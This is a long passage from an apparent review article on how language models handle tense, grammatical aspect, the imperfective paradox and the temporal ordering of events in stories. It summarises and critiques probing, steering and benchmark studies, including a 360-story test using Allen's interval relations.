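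The features found in English partly transferred to German. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% for the past and from 60% to 72% for the present, although the setting that gave 72% also lowered accuracy for the past to 53%. Accuracy for the future did not improve. Amplifying future features at both layers lowered it from 44% to 36% and raised accuracy on present questions to 69%. The experimenters suspect that German word order is the cause, because the main verb comes at the end of a future clause. German speakers also commonly use the present tense for future events, so an answer that the test counts as wrong may be correct German.

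### Why the future stands apart

In a two-dimensional map of the feature activations at layer 16, future sentences form a tight cluster, while past and present sentences mix. Tumurchuluun and colleagues attribute this to the word "will", which appears unchanged in every English future sentence. Past forms vary more, since some verbs take "-ed" and others are irregular, and present verbs are either bare or end in "-s".

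The transfer results support this explanation. The future transferred poorly to other languages, though it should have transferred easily if the cluster reflected future time. The past, which has no cluster of its own, transferred best.

*Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* finds the opposite grouping in Polish word vectors, where past forms stand apart while present and future forms mix. The present form of a Polish perfective verb refers to the future, so "zrobię" means "I will do", while the imperfective "robię" means "I am doing". The vectors come from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences it contains, so forms that share an ending tend to have similar vectors. In both languages, then, the tense with the most distinctive form stands apart.

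### Features shared across languages

The case for an abstract category is stronger for the past. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, searched for shared features in Llama-3-8B and in Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each of those languages and estimated how much each autoencoder feature influenced the probe's score m. Replacing features one at a time would have been slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

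effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a′ − a).

Here a is the feature's activation in one sentence, and a′ is its activation in a sentence that differs in the property, such as one with "was" instead of "is". If the score rises by 2 for each unit of activation and the activation falls by 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6.

For each property and language, the study kept the 32 most influential features. It measured the overlap between two languages as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Overlap reached 50%, or about 21 shared features. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared cut the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so a small group accounts for most of the drop.

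Brinkmann and colleagues also steered single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Amplifying one feature often changed the grammar of the translation, for instance from present to past tense, and rarely affected gender or number. They had to pick the features by hand and tune the steering strength for each property and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the output.

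Turkish marks the past with a suffix, while many common English verbs have irregular past forms. A feature that responds to the past in both languages can't be a detector for one word or suffix. Experiments in English alone could not rule that out. The translation tests compared only past with present, so they don't show whether languages also share a distinction between present and future.

Some grammatical features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes an early-layer feature that responds mainly to Bulgarian word endings, including those for tense and aspect. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement and found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy is enough to explain how much of the mechanism two languages share. A strong multilingual model therefore need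 not use the same representation of the future tense across languages.

### Aspect in Russian verbs

Russian verbs come in pairs, such as the imperfective "delat'" and the perfective "sdelat'", which both mean "to do". The imperfective presents an action as unbounded, and the perfective presents it as having reached a limit. In *Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models*, Katinskaia and Yangarber (2024) tested whether Russian versions of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa represent this limit. They described their study as the first on aspect in transformers, although *About Time* had already tested telicity and duration in English and French.

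Researchers hid the verb and separately added up the probabilities that the model gave to perfective and to imperfective verbs in the gap. In 750 contexts that allow only one aspect, the last six layers of the larger BERT model gave the correct aspect the higher total 82% to 88% of the time.

They then looked for boundedness in the surrounding words. "Suddenly" and "in five minutes" suggest a bounded action, while "every evening" and "began to" suggest an unbounded one. They trained classifiers on the vectors of such cue words to find directions for boundedness, then shifted the hidden verb's vector along those directions. At the last layer, a shift towards "unbounded" raised accuracy on imperfective verbs by 10.3 points and lowered it on perfective verbs by 18.3. Shifts towards "bounded" had the opposite effect. The effects were larger in contexts that allow either aspect and so contain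 few cues. Random shifts did not produce this pattern, and the intervention barely changed the prediction of singular and plural.

The classifiers' input did not include the verb, so the directions can't come from its prefix or ending. This result is therefore better evidence for a representation of meaning than the English future cluster, but it is not conclusive, because some cues also determine the verb's form. For example, Russian verbs meaning "begin" normally require an imperfective verb, so the classifiers may have learned which words go with which aspect.

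### When the verb form does not show the tense

A model with an abstract notion of time should distinguish a present state from a later one even when the verb looks the same. Lu, Jin and Yanaka (2025), in *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect*, tested this with 1,350 sentence pairs in each of Chinese and Japanese. In one pair, the premise is that Hanako will already have quit her job when Taro graduates next year, which does not entail the hypothesis that she has already quit. In Chinese, both sentences contain the marker "le", and only the clause about next year places the event in the future.

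On Chinese pairs of this type, Claude 3.5 was right 87% of the time. The other eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, were right at most 2.2% of the time. Llama accepted almost any conclusion in Chinese, so its failure is little evidence of how it handles time. But GPT-4 answered 81% of all the Chinese pairs correctly, so its failure was more specific to this type. Lu and colleagues suggest that models accept a conclusion when it repeats the wording of the premise. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also failed on Japanese pairs in which the verb endings differ.

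These models are now old, and Claude 3.5's score shows that the Chinese problem was already largely solvable in 2024. The other models failed to keep a future state separate from a present one, even with the words "next year".

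## Ongoing and completed events: the imperfective paradox test

Models that confuse a future result with a present one may also confuse an event in progress with a completed one. "The engineer was running" entails "the engineer ran", but "the engineer was building a house" does not entail "the engineer built a house", because the work may have stopped halfway. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox, and the usual imperfective form in English is the progressive, as in "was building". Similarly, in reports about software, "the server was running" entails "the server ran", but "the engineer was fixing the bug" does not entail "the engineer fixed the bug".

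Ma and Miyao (2026) tested language models on the paradox in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*. Most of the small open models they tried treated unfinished events as finished, while larger ones did much better. Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between finished and unfinished events internally but fail to use it. If they are right, a successful probe could be poor evidence of how a model reasons about time.

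### Why one inference holds and the other fails

Activities such as running have the sub-interval property: if an activity fills a period, it also fills every shorter period within it. Suppose Maria runs from 5:00 to 5:30. At 5:10 she is running and has already run for ten minutes, so "Maria ran" is true whatever happens next. Building a gazebo lacks this property. Suppose a carpenter builds one from Monday to Friday. On Wednesday the carpenter is building a gazebo but has not yet built one, because that takes the whole period from Monday to Friday.

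A theory of the progressive has to explain why "The carpenter was building a gazebo" is true even if a storm wrecks the work on Wednesday and no gazebo ever exists. In 1977 the linguist David Dowty proposed an explanation that uses possible worlds. A moment's inertia worlds are the ways history could continue from that moment if nothing interrupted the events already under way. On his account, the sentence is true of a moment if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in all of that moment's inertia worlds.

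Suppose the frame is up at noon on Wednesday and the storm arrives at three. In every inertia world for noon, the carpenter finishes on Friday, so the progressive sentence is true at noon. In the real world, which is not one of the inertia worlds, the storm stops the work, so "the carpenter built a gazebo" is false. The account depends on what counts as an interruption, which is not always obvious. If the storm was already forming at noon, one could argue that it was part of the normal course of events.

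Marc Moens and Mark Steedman proposed a simpler account, which Friedrich and colleagues call an elegant solution. They divide an event such as building a house into a preparatory process, a culmination and a consequent state. The progressive removes the culmination and leaves only the preparatory process. For a bug fix, the consequent state is that the code works, and "was fixing the bug" does not imply that the code ever reached that state.

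### Four hundred sentence pairs

Ma and Miyao chose 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs and used Google's Gemini to help write the sentences. Three native speakers then rated the sentences and corrected unnatural ones. Each verb appears in two pairs, one with an interruption and one without, which gives four groups of 100 pairs.

| Group | Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted telic | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |
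| Interrupted atelic | The athletes were running, but a hailstorm began | The athletes ran | True |
| Plain telic | The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
| Plain atelic | The athletes were running | The athletes ran | True |

The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician, to make no common-sense assumptions and to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". In either telic group, "True" means that the model has wrongly treated the event as complete. Ma and Miyao call this tendency teleological bias and measure it, for a group G, as

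bias rate(G) = (items in G answered "True") / (all items in G).

A model that always answered "True" would get every atelic pair right, so high accuracy on those pairs alone doesn't show that a model can tell atelic from telic events. The experimenters therefore also computed an aspectual awareness gap, the accuracy on the plain atelic pairs minus the bias rate on the plain telic pairs. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, and one that always answers "True" scores 1 − 1 = 0. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.98 − 0.98 = 0.

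### What small models answered

The seven models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. With the basic prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered "True" for 53% of the plain telic pairs, and the other six did so for 94% to 100%. All seven got at least 97% of the plain atelic pairs right. Ma and Miyao conclude that most of the models follow a crude rule that anyone who was doing something did it, whatever the verb.

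The models also answered "True" to between 46% and 75% of the telic pairs in which the premise described an interruption. The interruption lowered the rate for most models. Llama's fell from 98% to 51% and DeepSeek's 7B chat model's from 100% to 47%, but Qwen's was 53% without an interruption and 55% with one.

Accuracy on the interrupted telic pairs was much lower than these rates suggest, between 3% and 47%, because "Unknown" also counted as wrong. Google's Gemma-2-9B, for instance, answered "True" to half of them and "False" to only 3%. The share of "True" answers is a better measure of failure than accuracy, because "Unknown" is a defensible answer to some of these pairs. The prompt forbids assumptions, and a carpenter whose frame has blown down, for example, can start again.

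Part of the bias could be a general preference for the answer "True". The test has no control sentence such as "The carpenter wanted to build a gazebo", which also doesn't entail completion but contains no progressive. If a model answered "True" to that as well, its problem would be broader than aspect.

Ma and Miyao suggest a different cause, which is that people tend to write about goals when someone achieves them. A model trained on such text would learn that people who are building a house usually finish it. In their tests, the models averaged 46% accuracy on interrupted pairs for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as crossing something, and 18% for verbs of creation. But only eight of the telic verbs were motion verbs, so a single item changes a model's score for that class by 12.5 points.

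### Changing the prompt

Three other prompts were meant to reduce the bias. The first gave the model the linguistic rule, with "was building" and "was running" among its examples. The second, a chain-of-thought prompt, asked the model to consider, before answering, whether the action had an endpoint and was completed. The third asked for three scenarios in which the action takes place but the result does not follow.

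Each cell below gives two percentages: the bias rate on plain telic pairs (which should be low), then accuracy on plain atelic pairs (which should be high).

| Model | Basic | Rule given | Reasoning | Three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 98 | 45 / 99 | 33 / 65 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 56 / 66 | 11 / 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 / 97 | 9 / 72 | 3 / 37 | 0 / 2 |
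| Yi-1.5-9B | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 13 / 44 | 0 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 94 | 100 / 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 / 100 | 40 / 88 | 2 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 97 / 100 | 67 / 98 | 62 / 97 | 20 / 24 |

Giving models the rule worked best. It more than halved Llama's bias without reducing its accuracy on atelic verbs, and it gave Qwen the largest gap of any small model, 0.63. It barely affected Mistral and had no effect on DeepSeek. Reasoning produced a lower bias than the rule did in every model, but it made most of them less likely to infer that someone who was running had run. Asking for scenarios removed the bias in four models, but their accuracy on atelic verbs fell to 10% or less.

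Ma and Miyao describe this as a calibration crisis, in which models go from accepting every conclusion to rejecting every one. The wording of the prompts probably contributed. Requesting scenarios presupposes that such scenarios exist, but nobody can have been running without having run. Asking whether the action was completed also makes little sense for an activity, which has no endpoint. One published model answer described the athletes' running as still going on or at least not explicitly completed. It would be fairer to ask first whether the event has an endpoint, and to ask about completion only if it does.

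### Larger models

The experimenters ran the basic prompt on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The figures are percentages.

| Size | Bias rate, plain telic | Accuracy, plain atelic | Accuracy, interrupted telic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| 7B | 53 | 97 | 20 |
| 14B | 61 | 98 | 24 |
| 32B | 9 | 92 | 53 |
| 72B | 16 | 97 | 43 |

Most of the bias disappears between 14B and 32B, and the larger models keep their accuracy on atelic verbs. So they have learned to treat the two kinds of verb differently, and they do this better than small models did with any prompt. The paper calls the improvement monotonic, but the 14B model did slightly worse than the 7B, and the 72B slightly worse than the 32B, differences of seven or eight sentences out of 100. Interrupted telic events remained difficult even at 72B, although some of the errors may again be "Unknown"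 answers.

Ma and Miyao did not test any frontier models from 2026. Most of the bias was already gone in a 32B model from 2024 under the basic prompt, so the scores of the 7B to 9B models don't indicate what current frontier models can do.

### How people answer

The correct answers in the test come from semantic theory, which ordinary speakers often disagree with. The native speakers judged only whether the sentences were grammatical, natural and clear, and did not judge the inferences.

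Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native speakers about 50 verb phrases. A typical question was whether "I ate a strawberry" must be true if "I was eating a strawberry" is true. Theory predicts "No" for 30 telic phrases, but only four drew mostly "No" answers: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Fourteen drew mostly "Yes", and opinion was divided on the other twelve. One participant reported estimating how likely the person was to finish, and people abandon writing a novel far more often than eating a strawberry.

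If participants said "Yes" only because no interruption came to mind, mentioning one should change their answers. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, tested this with sentences such as "I was boiling an egg, but my camping stove ran out of fuel". Answers moved towards "No" for almost all achievements but for only about half of the accomplishments. Most people had already answered "No" for writing a novel. Answers for other phrases stayed divided. Some people accept that they read a book even if they never finished the last chapter, and someone who threw away a rotten orange may have peeled it first.

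A model's answer of "True" to "was eating, so ate" may therefore rest on the same practical guess that many people make. But world knowledge can't explain why six of the small models gave that answer for nearly every telic verb, including verbs for events that people often leave unfinished.

The same 2025 study asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the questions 100 times per phrase at each of three randomness settings. Without context, GPT-4 answered "Yes" 94% of the time for eating a strawberry and never for building a house. Once the sentence mentioned an interruption, it answered "Yes" less than 5% of the time for 19 of the 20 accomplishments. The exception was reading a book, where "Yes" answers rose from 0% to 85% after the speaker said they never finished it. The small models behaved very differently, although the questions for GPT-4 used other sentences and offered no "Unknown"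 option. GPT-4's answers were usually much more uniform than those of people, who remained divided on many of these phrases.

### Completion inside stories

Isolated sentences give a model little context, and a story might help by making clear what happened. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short stories from earlier research on human readers. Each story had two versions, one with a sentence such as "Lena ran down the stairs" and the other with "Lena was running down the stairs". Seven models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, judged statements such as "Lena downstairs" and "Lena not downstairs".

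After the simple past, the models were 88% and 89% accurate on the two kinds of statement, close to people's 88% and 93%. After the progressive, they accepted the correct "not downstairs" only 18% of the time, compared with 71% for people. They rejected "downstairs" 35% of the time, compared with 61% for people. Accuracy stayed low when the experimenters removed the rest of the story, and larger models were not clearly better.

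However, these figures are based on a different standard from Ma and Miyao's. "Lena was running down the stairs" implies that she had not arrived at that moment, but she may well have arrived by the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues count "not downstairs" as true, while by Ma and Miyao's standard the outcome would be unknown. Models could answer "Both" or "Can't Decide", but did so in only 9% of responses, so noncommittal answers account for few of the errors. The gap between models and people is more informative than the models' raw accuracy, because the ambiguity was the same for both.

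Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, compared answers to paradox questions with and without a five-sentence story. With the story, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.37 to 0.69 on items whose correct answer was "True" and from 0.50 to 0.64 on "False" items. Llama-3.1-70B improved less, from 0.41 to 0.44 on "True" items and from 0.46 to 0.56 on "False" items. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on "True" items.

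These scores are weaker evidence about aspect than they seem. Vallurupalli and Ferraro derived the correct answers from whether a character achieved a goal in the story, so a model without the story often had no way to know the answer. Their main example, "Sam was sleeping well", describes an activity, so it does entail "Sam slept well". GPT-4o's improvement shows that it can use a story to work out an outcome, which it could do without relying on the verb form. When Vallurupalli and Ferraro simply asked whether an outcome was true in a story, GPT-4o's F1 scores were the same whether they described the outcome as ongoing or completed.

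### What telicity classifiers detect

A model can solve the paradox only if it distinguishes telic from atelic clauses, one of the few aspectual distinctions that earlier studies have probed. *About Time* combined existing collections into 6,173 English sentences labelled as telic or atelic. It tested fully fine-tuned models from the BERT generation, as well as classifiers that used the verb's vector from each layer of an unmodified model. Both worked well, so the models had picked up much of the information during pretraining. They performed worse when the context conflicted with the verb's usual class, and errors in complex sentences were related to verb tense and word order. Friedrich and colleagues add that the models were highly confident whether or not they were right.

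A more recent method avoids labelled training data. *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* adds "in an hour" or "for an hour" to a sentence and compares how unexpected the results are to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. If S is the total surprisal, measured in bits, and n is the number of tokens in the original sentence, the score is

ΔS = [S(with "for an hour") − S(with "in an hour")] / (n + 3).

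Suppose "She ate an apple" has four tokens and each adverbial adds three. If the total surprisal is 42 bits with "for an hour" and 35 bits with "in an hour", then ΔS = (42 − 35)/7 = 1, and the positive score marks the sentence as telic.

The experimenters labelled children's speech in this way and trained a classifier on twelve grammatical and lexical features. The classifier reproduced the labels perfectly by checking for a determiner, such as "an" or "the", after the verb. They interpret this as a fact about how children learn telicity, but the labels came from GPT-2, so the rule may equally describe how GPT-2 tells the two kinds of sentence apart. The rule is also a poor one for English in general, because "she pushed the cart" has a determiner and is atelic. A telicity probe could succeed on many datasets with the same shortcut.

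### Whether models encode the difference but do not use it

Ma and Miyao base their claim about encoding on the similarity between verb forms such as "was building" and "built". They computed a vector for each form by averaging over its word pieces, measured the cosine similarity between the two, and compared it with the bias rate for four classes of telic verb. If models inferred that events were completed because they confused the two forms, the classes with the most similar forms should have had the highest bias. Instead, the correlation was negative (r = −0.93). Motion verbs had a median similarity of about 0.78 and the lowest bias, while creation verbs had a similarity of about 0.75 and a higher bias. Ma and Miyao infer that the models encode the distinction, but that a strong expectation of success overrides it when the models answer.

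The vectors came from BERT, which was not one of the models tested. The comparison also has only four data points. With four points, two unrelated and normally distributed quantities are equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1, so a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 (p = 1 − |r| = 0.07).

Better data of the same kind would not settle the question either. "Was building" contains a word that "built" lacks, so their vectors can differ even if the model does not represent completion. Recognising the progressive is also not enough, because "was running" is progressive too but does entail "ran". A model has to combine the verb form with the telicity of the clause. Klerings and colleagues' probes identified grammatical aspect almost perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the tested models. This is better evidence that those models encode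 the verb form, but the probes also leave out telicity.

In *Investigating Aspect Features in Contextualized Embeddings with Semantic Scales and Distributional Similarity*, Li, Chersoni and Hsu (2024) built a telicity scale by subtracting the vectors of a few activity verbs from those of a few accomplishment verbs, then projected other verbs of both classes onto it. The two classes differed significantly in every layer of BERT and in all but the last layer of GPT-2. Each verb's vector was an average over 20 sentences, so the scale measures the verb's usual class rather than the telicity of a particular clause.

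They then compared each verb's vector in the simple past with its vector in the progressive. If the vectors reflected the paradox, the two forms would be closer for activities, where one entails the other, than for accomplishments. Only the early layers of BERT showed this pattern. So telicity can be readable in nearly every layer even when the similarity between verb forms doesn't follow the entailment. This is evidence against Ma and Miyao's use of that similarity to decide what a model encodes. The result doesn't show that the models fail to use telicity, because Li and colleagues didn't test them on any inferences.

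In a behavioural experiment, de Langis and colleagues ended each story with a surprise, such as a sudden loud noise, and asked what caused it. Both people and models named an earlier event more often when it was in the progressive, as in "Rob was washing the dishes". Llama-3.1-70B came close to human readers on this question but was far from them when judging completion. It must therefore detect the verb form, which affects some of its answers. The researchers also found that the models could define aspect correctly but failed to apply it. Neither the answers about causes nor the correct definitions show that the models had inferred from a given sentence that the event might be unfinished.

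Showing that models that fail the test still contain the information needed to pass it would require probing them on the sentences they get wrong. The probe would have to predict whether the progressive entails the simple past, and it should be tested on verbs that are absent from its training data. The test sentences should include both "was eating an apple" and "was eating apples", so that the verb alone does not determine the answer, and cases such as "was pushing the cart", so that the determiner alone does not either. If the probe were right on most of the sentences that a model got wrong, that model would contain the information.

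An intervention would then have to show that the model does not use the telicity it encodes. The experimenter could replace the telicity component of "was eating apples" with that of "was eating an apple" and ask again whether the person ate what the sentence mentions. The answer should change from "True" to "Unknown" if the model uses telicity and stay the same if it does not. An unchanged answer could also mean that the experimenter found the wrong direction, so the procedure should first succeed in a model that passes the test, such as Qwen2.5-32B. To show that an expectation of success causes the bias, the experimenter would also have to vary how likely people are to finish each event and check that the bias rises with that likelihood.

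## Before and after in a story: rebuilding the order of events in 360 narratives

Whether an event has ended also affects how it relates in time to other events. If an engineer was still fixing a bug when the server crashed, the crash happened during the repair or cut it short. Readers of a story make many such judgements and combine them into a timeline, even when the story presents events out of order.

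*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can rebuild the order of events in whole stories. Five models read 360 short narratives and had to give the temporal relation between every pair of events in each.

### Allen's thirteen relations

"Precedes" and "overlaps" are enough to build a timeline, but when an outage and a repair overlap, for example, they don't show which began first. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen proposed a finer scheme that compares the starts and ends of two intervals. In the table, A is an outage and B is a repair that lasts from 10:00 to 12:00.

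| Relation | Condition | Example times for A |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends, then B starts after a gap | 8:00–9:00 |
| A meets B | A ends exactly when B starts | 8:00–10:00 |
| A overlaps B | A starts first and ends partway through B | 9:00–11:00 |
| A starts B | Both start together and A ends first | 10:00–11:00 |
| A during B | A starts after B and ends before it | 10:30–11:30 |
| A finishes B | A starts later and both end together | 11:00–12:00 |
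| A equals B | Both start and end together | 10:00–12:00 |

Each of the first six has a converse. If A is before B, then B is after A, and if A is during B, then B contains A. That makes thirteen relations, and any two intervals stand in exactly one of them.

Two relations can determine a third. If the outage meets the repair and the repair meets a review, then the outage is before the review, because the repair takes up some time in between. Often, though, two relations leave several possibilities. Suppose the outage lasts from 9:00 to 11:00 and overlaps the repair, and the repair overlaps the review. The outage is before the review if the review starts at 11:30, meets it if the review starts at 11:00, and overlaps it if the review starts at 10:30. Of the 169 ways to combine two relations, 97 give a single answer. The least informative combinations, such as "A is before B and B is after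 C", allow all thirteen relations.

A set of answers can also be contradictory even when each is plausible by itself. Suppose a model answers that A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. Then B and C both start when A ends, and B ends when C starts, so B would have to end at the moment it starts, which is impossible for an interval. Sakhawat and colleagues check for such contradictions by translating every answer into an order of starts and ends and looking for a loop in which some moment comes before itself.

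### A full timeline for each story

The researchers wrote the stories themselves. Most are personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and the rest include literary pieces with flashbacks and engineering timelines. Only 22 of the 360 stories mention a year or a day of the month, so a model has to rely on phrases such as "two weeks later", on tense and on the plot. The stories have between 8 and 78 events, with a median of 17, which gives 101,880 pairs of events.

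The prompt contained the story, a numbered list of its events and a definition of each relation. The model had to return a matrix with one row and one column per event. Half of the matrix was enough to score the answers. The other half covered the same pairs in reverse, so if one cell contained "before", its mirror image should have contained "after".

In the scored half, the right answer was "before" for 60.7% of pairs, because the event lists mostly follow the stories and the stories mostly follow time. A rule that always answers "before" therefore has an accuracy of 60.7% without reading anything. Macro-F1 exposes it by computing a score for each relation and averaging them. For one relation,

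F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct and R is the share of the true cases that the model finds. For "before", the rule has P = 0.607 and R = 1, so F1 is 0.755. For the other twelve relations it is 0, and the average is 0.755/13 = 0.058.

Below, the last two columns cover only the pairs that a model answered in a readable form. All figures except macro-F1 are percentages.

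| Model | Pairs answered | Accuracy, all pairs | Macro-F1, all pairs | Accuracy, answered pairs | Always "before", same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0 | 45.2 | 0.270 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1 | 35.0 | 0.215 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7 | 32.8 | 0.128 | 56.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5 | 20.2 | 0.119 | 58.5 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 4.9 | 63.3 |

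No model matched the rule's 60.7% accuracy, but all except Mistral-Nemo beat its macro-F1. On just the pairs they answered, DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna clearly beat the rule on both measures.

### How much of the loss was formatting

The low accuracy comes mostly from rows of the wrong length. If a row has one symbol too many, it is unclear which column each symbol belongs to, so the scoring program discarded the whole row. It discarded 18.3% of DeepSeek's rows and 33.0% of GPT-6-Luna's. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by one symbol.

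Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a program that tolerated more errors. Suppose a row should read "before, before, before, during" and the model writes one extra "before". The program can keep the first three answers because they are "before" whether one counts from the left or from the right, and only the fourth is lost. The program also filled gaps from the mirror half of the matrix.

The repair raised the share of pairs with an answer from 60.0% to 83.6% for DeepSeek and from 48.1% to 87.0% for GPT-6-Luna. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to about 63%, which is within the margin of error of the rule's. GPT-6-Luna's rose to 58.0%, closing about nine tenths of its gap with the rule. Formatting explains less of the shortfall for Qwen, which rose only from 20.2% to 36.1%. Macro-F1 improved much less, to 0.301 for DeepSeek and 0.243 for GPT-6-Luna, because the models still did poorly on the rarer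 relations.

Large stories lower DeepSeek's score the most. The 33 stories with more than 40 events contain 39.5% of all pairs, and DeepSeek answered only a third of the pairs in those stories. In stories with 8 to 15 events, where it answered nearly every pair, its macro-F1 was 0.494 and its accuracy on answered pairs was 82%. These results are probably the fairest estimate of how well it orders events, though short stories may also have simpler plots.

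### Overlaps and the ends of events

DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". No model scored above 0.07 for "overlaps" or its converse. These two relations make up only 2.5% of pairs, so the estimates are rough, but the models clearly missed almost all of them. DeepSeek labelled 24% of the true overlaps as "before".

Recognising an overlap requires knowing when the first event ended, which stories rarely mention. "The outage began at nine, and the engineer started the repair at ten" leaves open whether the outage ended before, during or after the repair. When the four main models answered incorrectly, they got the order of the first event's end and the second event's start wrong in 68% to 74% of cases. The models in the previous section had a related difficulty determining whether an event had reached its end at all.

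Overlaps are much easier for models when the question states when each event starts and ends. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) gave models the start and end years of two events and asked about one relation. For example, a model was told that the fourth cholera pandemic lasted from 1863 to 1875 and the Second World War from 1939 to 1945, and had to answer "True" or "False" to whether the first came before the second without any overlap. GPT-4o was right on 88% of the overlap questions and 87% of all questions, and three worked examples raised the overall figure to 95%. Its worst relation was "equals", at 69%. These scores are not directly comparable with those for the stories, because guessing gets 50% here and far less when choosing among thirteen relations. Still, GPT-4o is older than the models that failed on the stories, which suggests that the hard part is working out from the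 text when each event starts and ends.

Smaller models did poorly even when given the years. Mistral-7B scored 50%, Mixtral-8x7B 54% and Phi-3-mini 56%. Llama-3.1-8B's 13% and Gemma-2-9B's 9% are uninformative, because these models often failed to answer "True" or "False". When Islakoglu and Kalo replaced the event names with "Event A" and "Event B", GPT-4o fell from 87% to 78%. They suspect that models partly rely on remembered facts about the events. The letters may also be easier to mix up than names like "cholera pandemic" and "World War II".

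### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Sakhawat and colleagues' matrices contain two answers for each pair, so a model's answers can be checked for consistency. Among pairs with both answers, the two contradicted each other in 0.3% of cases for DeepSeek, 6.4% for GPT-6-Luna, 21.3% for Gemini and 37.6% for Qwen. Of DeepSeek's 242 complete timelines, 212 had no contradictions, although a quarter of its answers were wrong.

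Labeling every pair in the list "before" gives a consistent timeline in which the events happen one after another, but it describes most stories badly. Checking for logical consistency rules out impossible timelines, but consistency isn't enough to identify the right one among the many that are possible.

The researchers also used a solver to find a timeline without contradictions that changed as few of each model's answers as possible. On the pairs a model had answered, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for DeepSeek and by at most 2.5 for any of the four main models. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 6 to 14 points, but only because the solver filled in the missing answers. Filling every gap with "before" was more accurate, at 70.2% for DeepSeek compared with 59.1% for the solver.

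The paper concludes that models fail mostly at reading relations from the text, rather than at combining them. It bases this on DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart, only 4.4% of which involved a pair whose relation followed from two others the model had got right. Among correct answers, the figure was 78%. However, the errors include missing answers, which make up nearly three quarters of DeepSeek's errors over all pairs. A missing row of answers removes many of the needed premises, so 4.4% probably understates how often the model had the premises and failed to combine them.

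The reference answers also contain 640 contradictions across 32 stories, all of the form "A meets B, B meets C, A meets C". The experimenters did not measure how often two annotators agree, so nobody knows what a careful human reader would score.

Contradictions are more common when a model gets the two questions separately. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found incoherent answers in at least 27% of predictions from the models of that time. One cause may be how models process the question. *Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced answers about event order to a small set of attention heads, the parallel units of attention in each layer. These heads attend either to time words such as "before" or to the punctuation and other marks that divide the prompt. Adjusting their attention improved performance, so a model may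 sometimes contradict itself because it gives the word "before" or "after" too little weight.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to fix this with a prompt. Asked whether a couple married after they moved to Maine, for example, the model first writes and answers the opposite question, with "before" in place of "after". It then reconsiders the original question using both answers. Reversing the answer to the opposite question worked less well, since that answer may be wrong.

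With Llama-3-8B and a set of paired before/after questions, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.9% and the inconsistency score fell from 57.6% to 32.7%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the inconsistency score only to 50.0%. But this score counts a group of questions as inconsistent if any answer in it is wrong, so a model that confidently reverses the order of two events is scored as inconsistent even though its answers agree with each other.

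If every group is a pair, the two figures can be used to work out the share of pairs with one wrong answer (x) and the share with two (y). The inconsistency score is x + y, and the share of wrong answers is x/2 + y. By this calculation, switching from the ordinary prompt to the counterfactual prompt removed most of the real contradictions, reducing x from 46% to 17%. The share of pairs in which the model was consistent and wrong, y, rose slightly from 12% to 16%.

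### When the story tells the later event first

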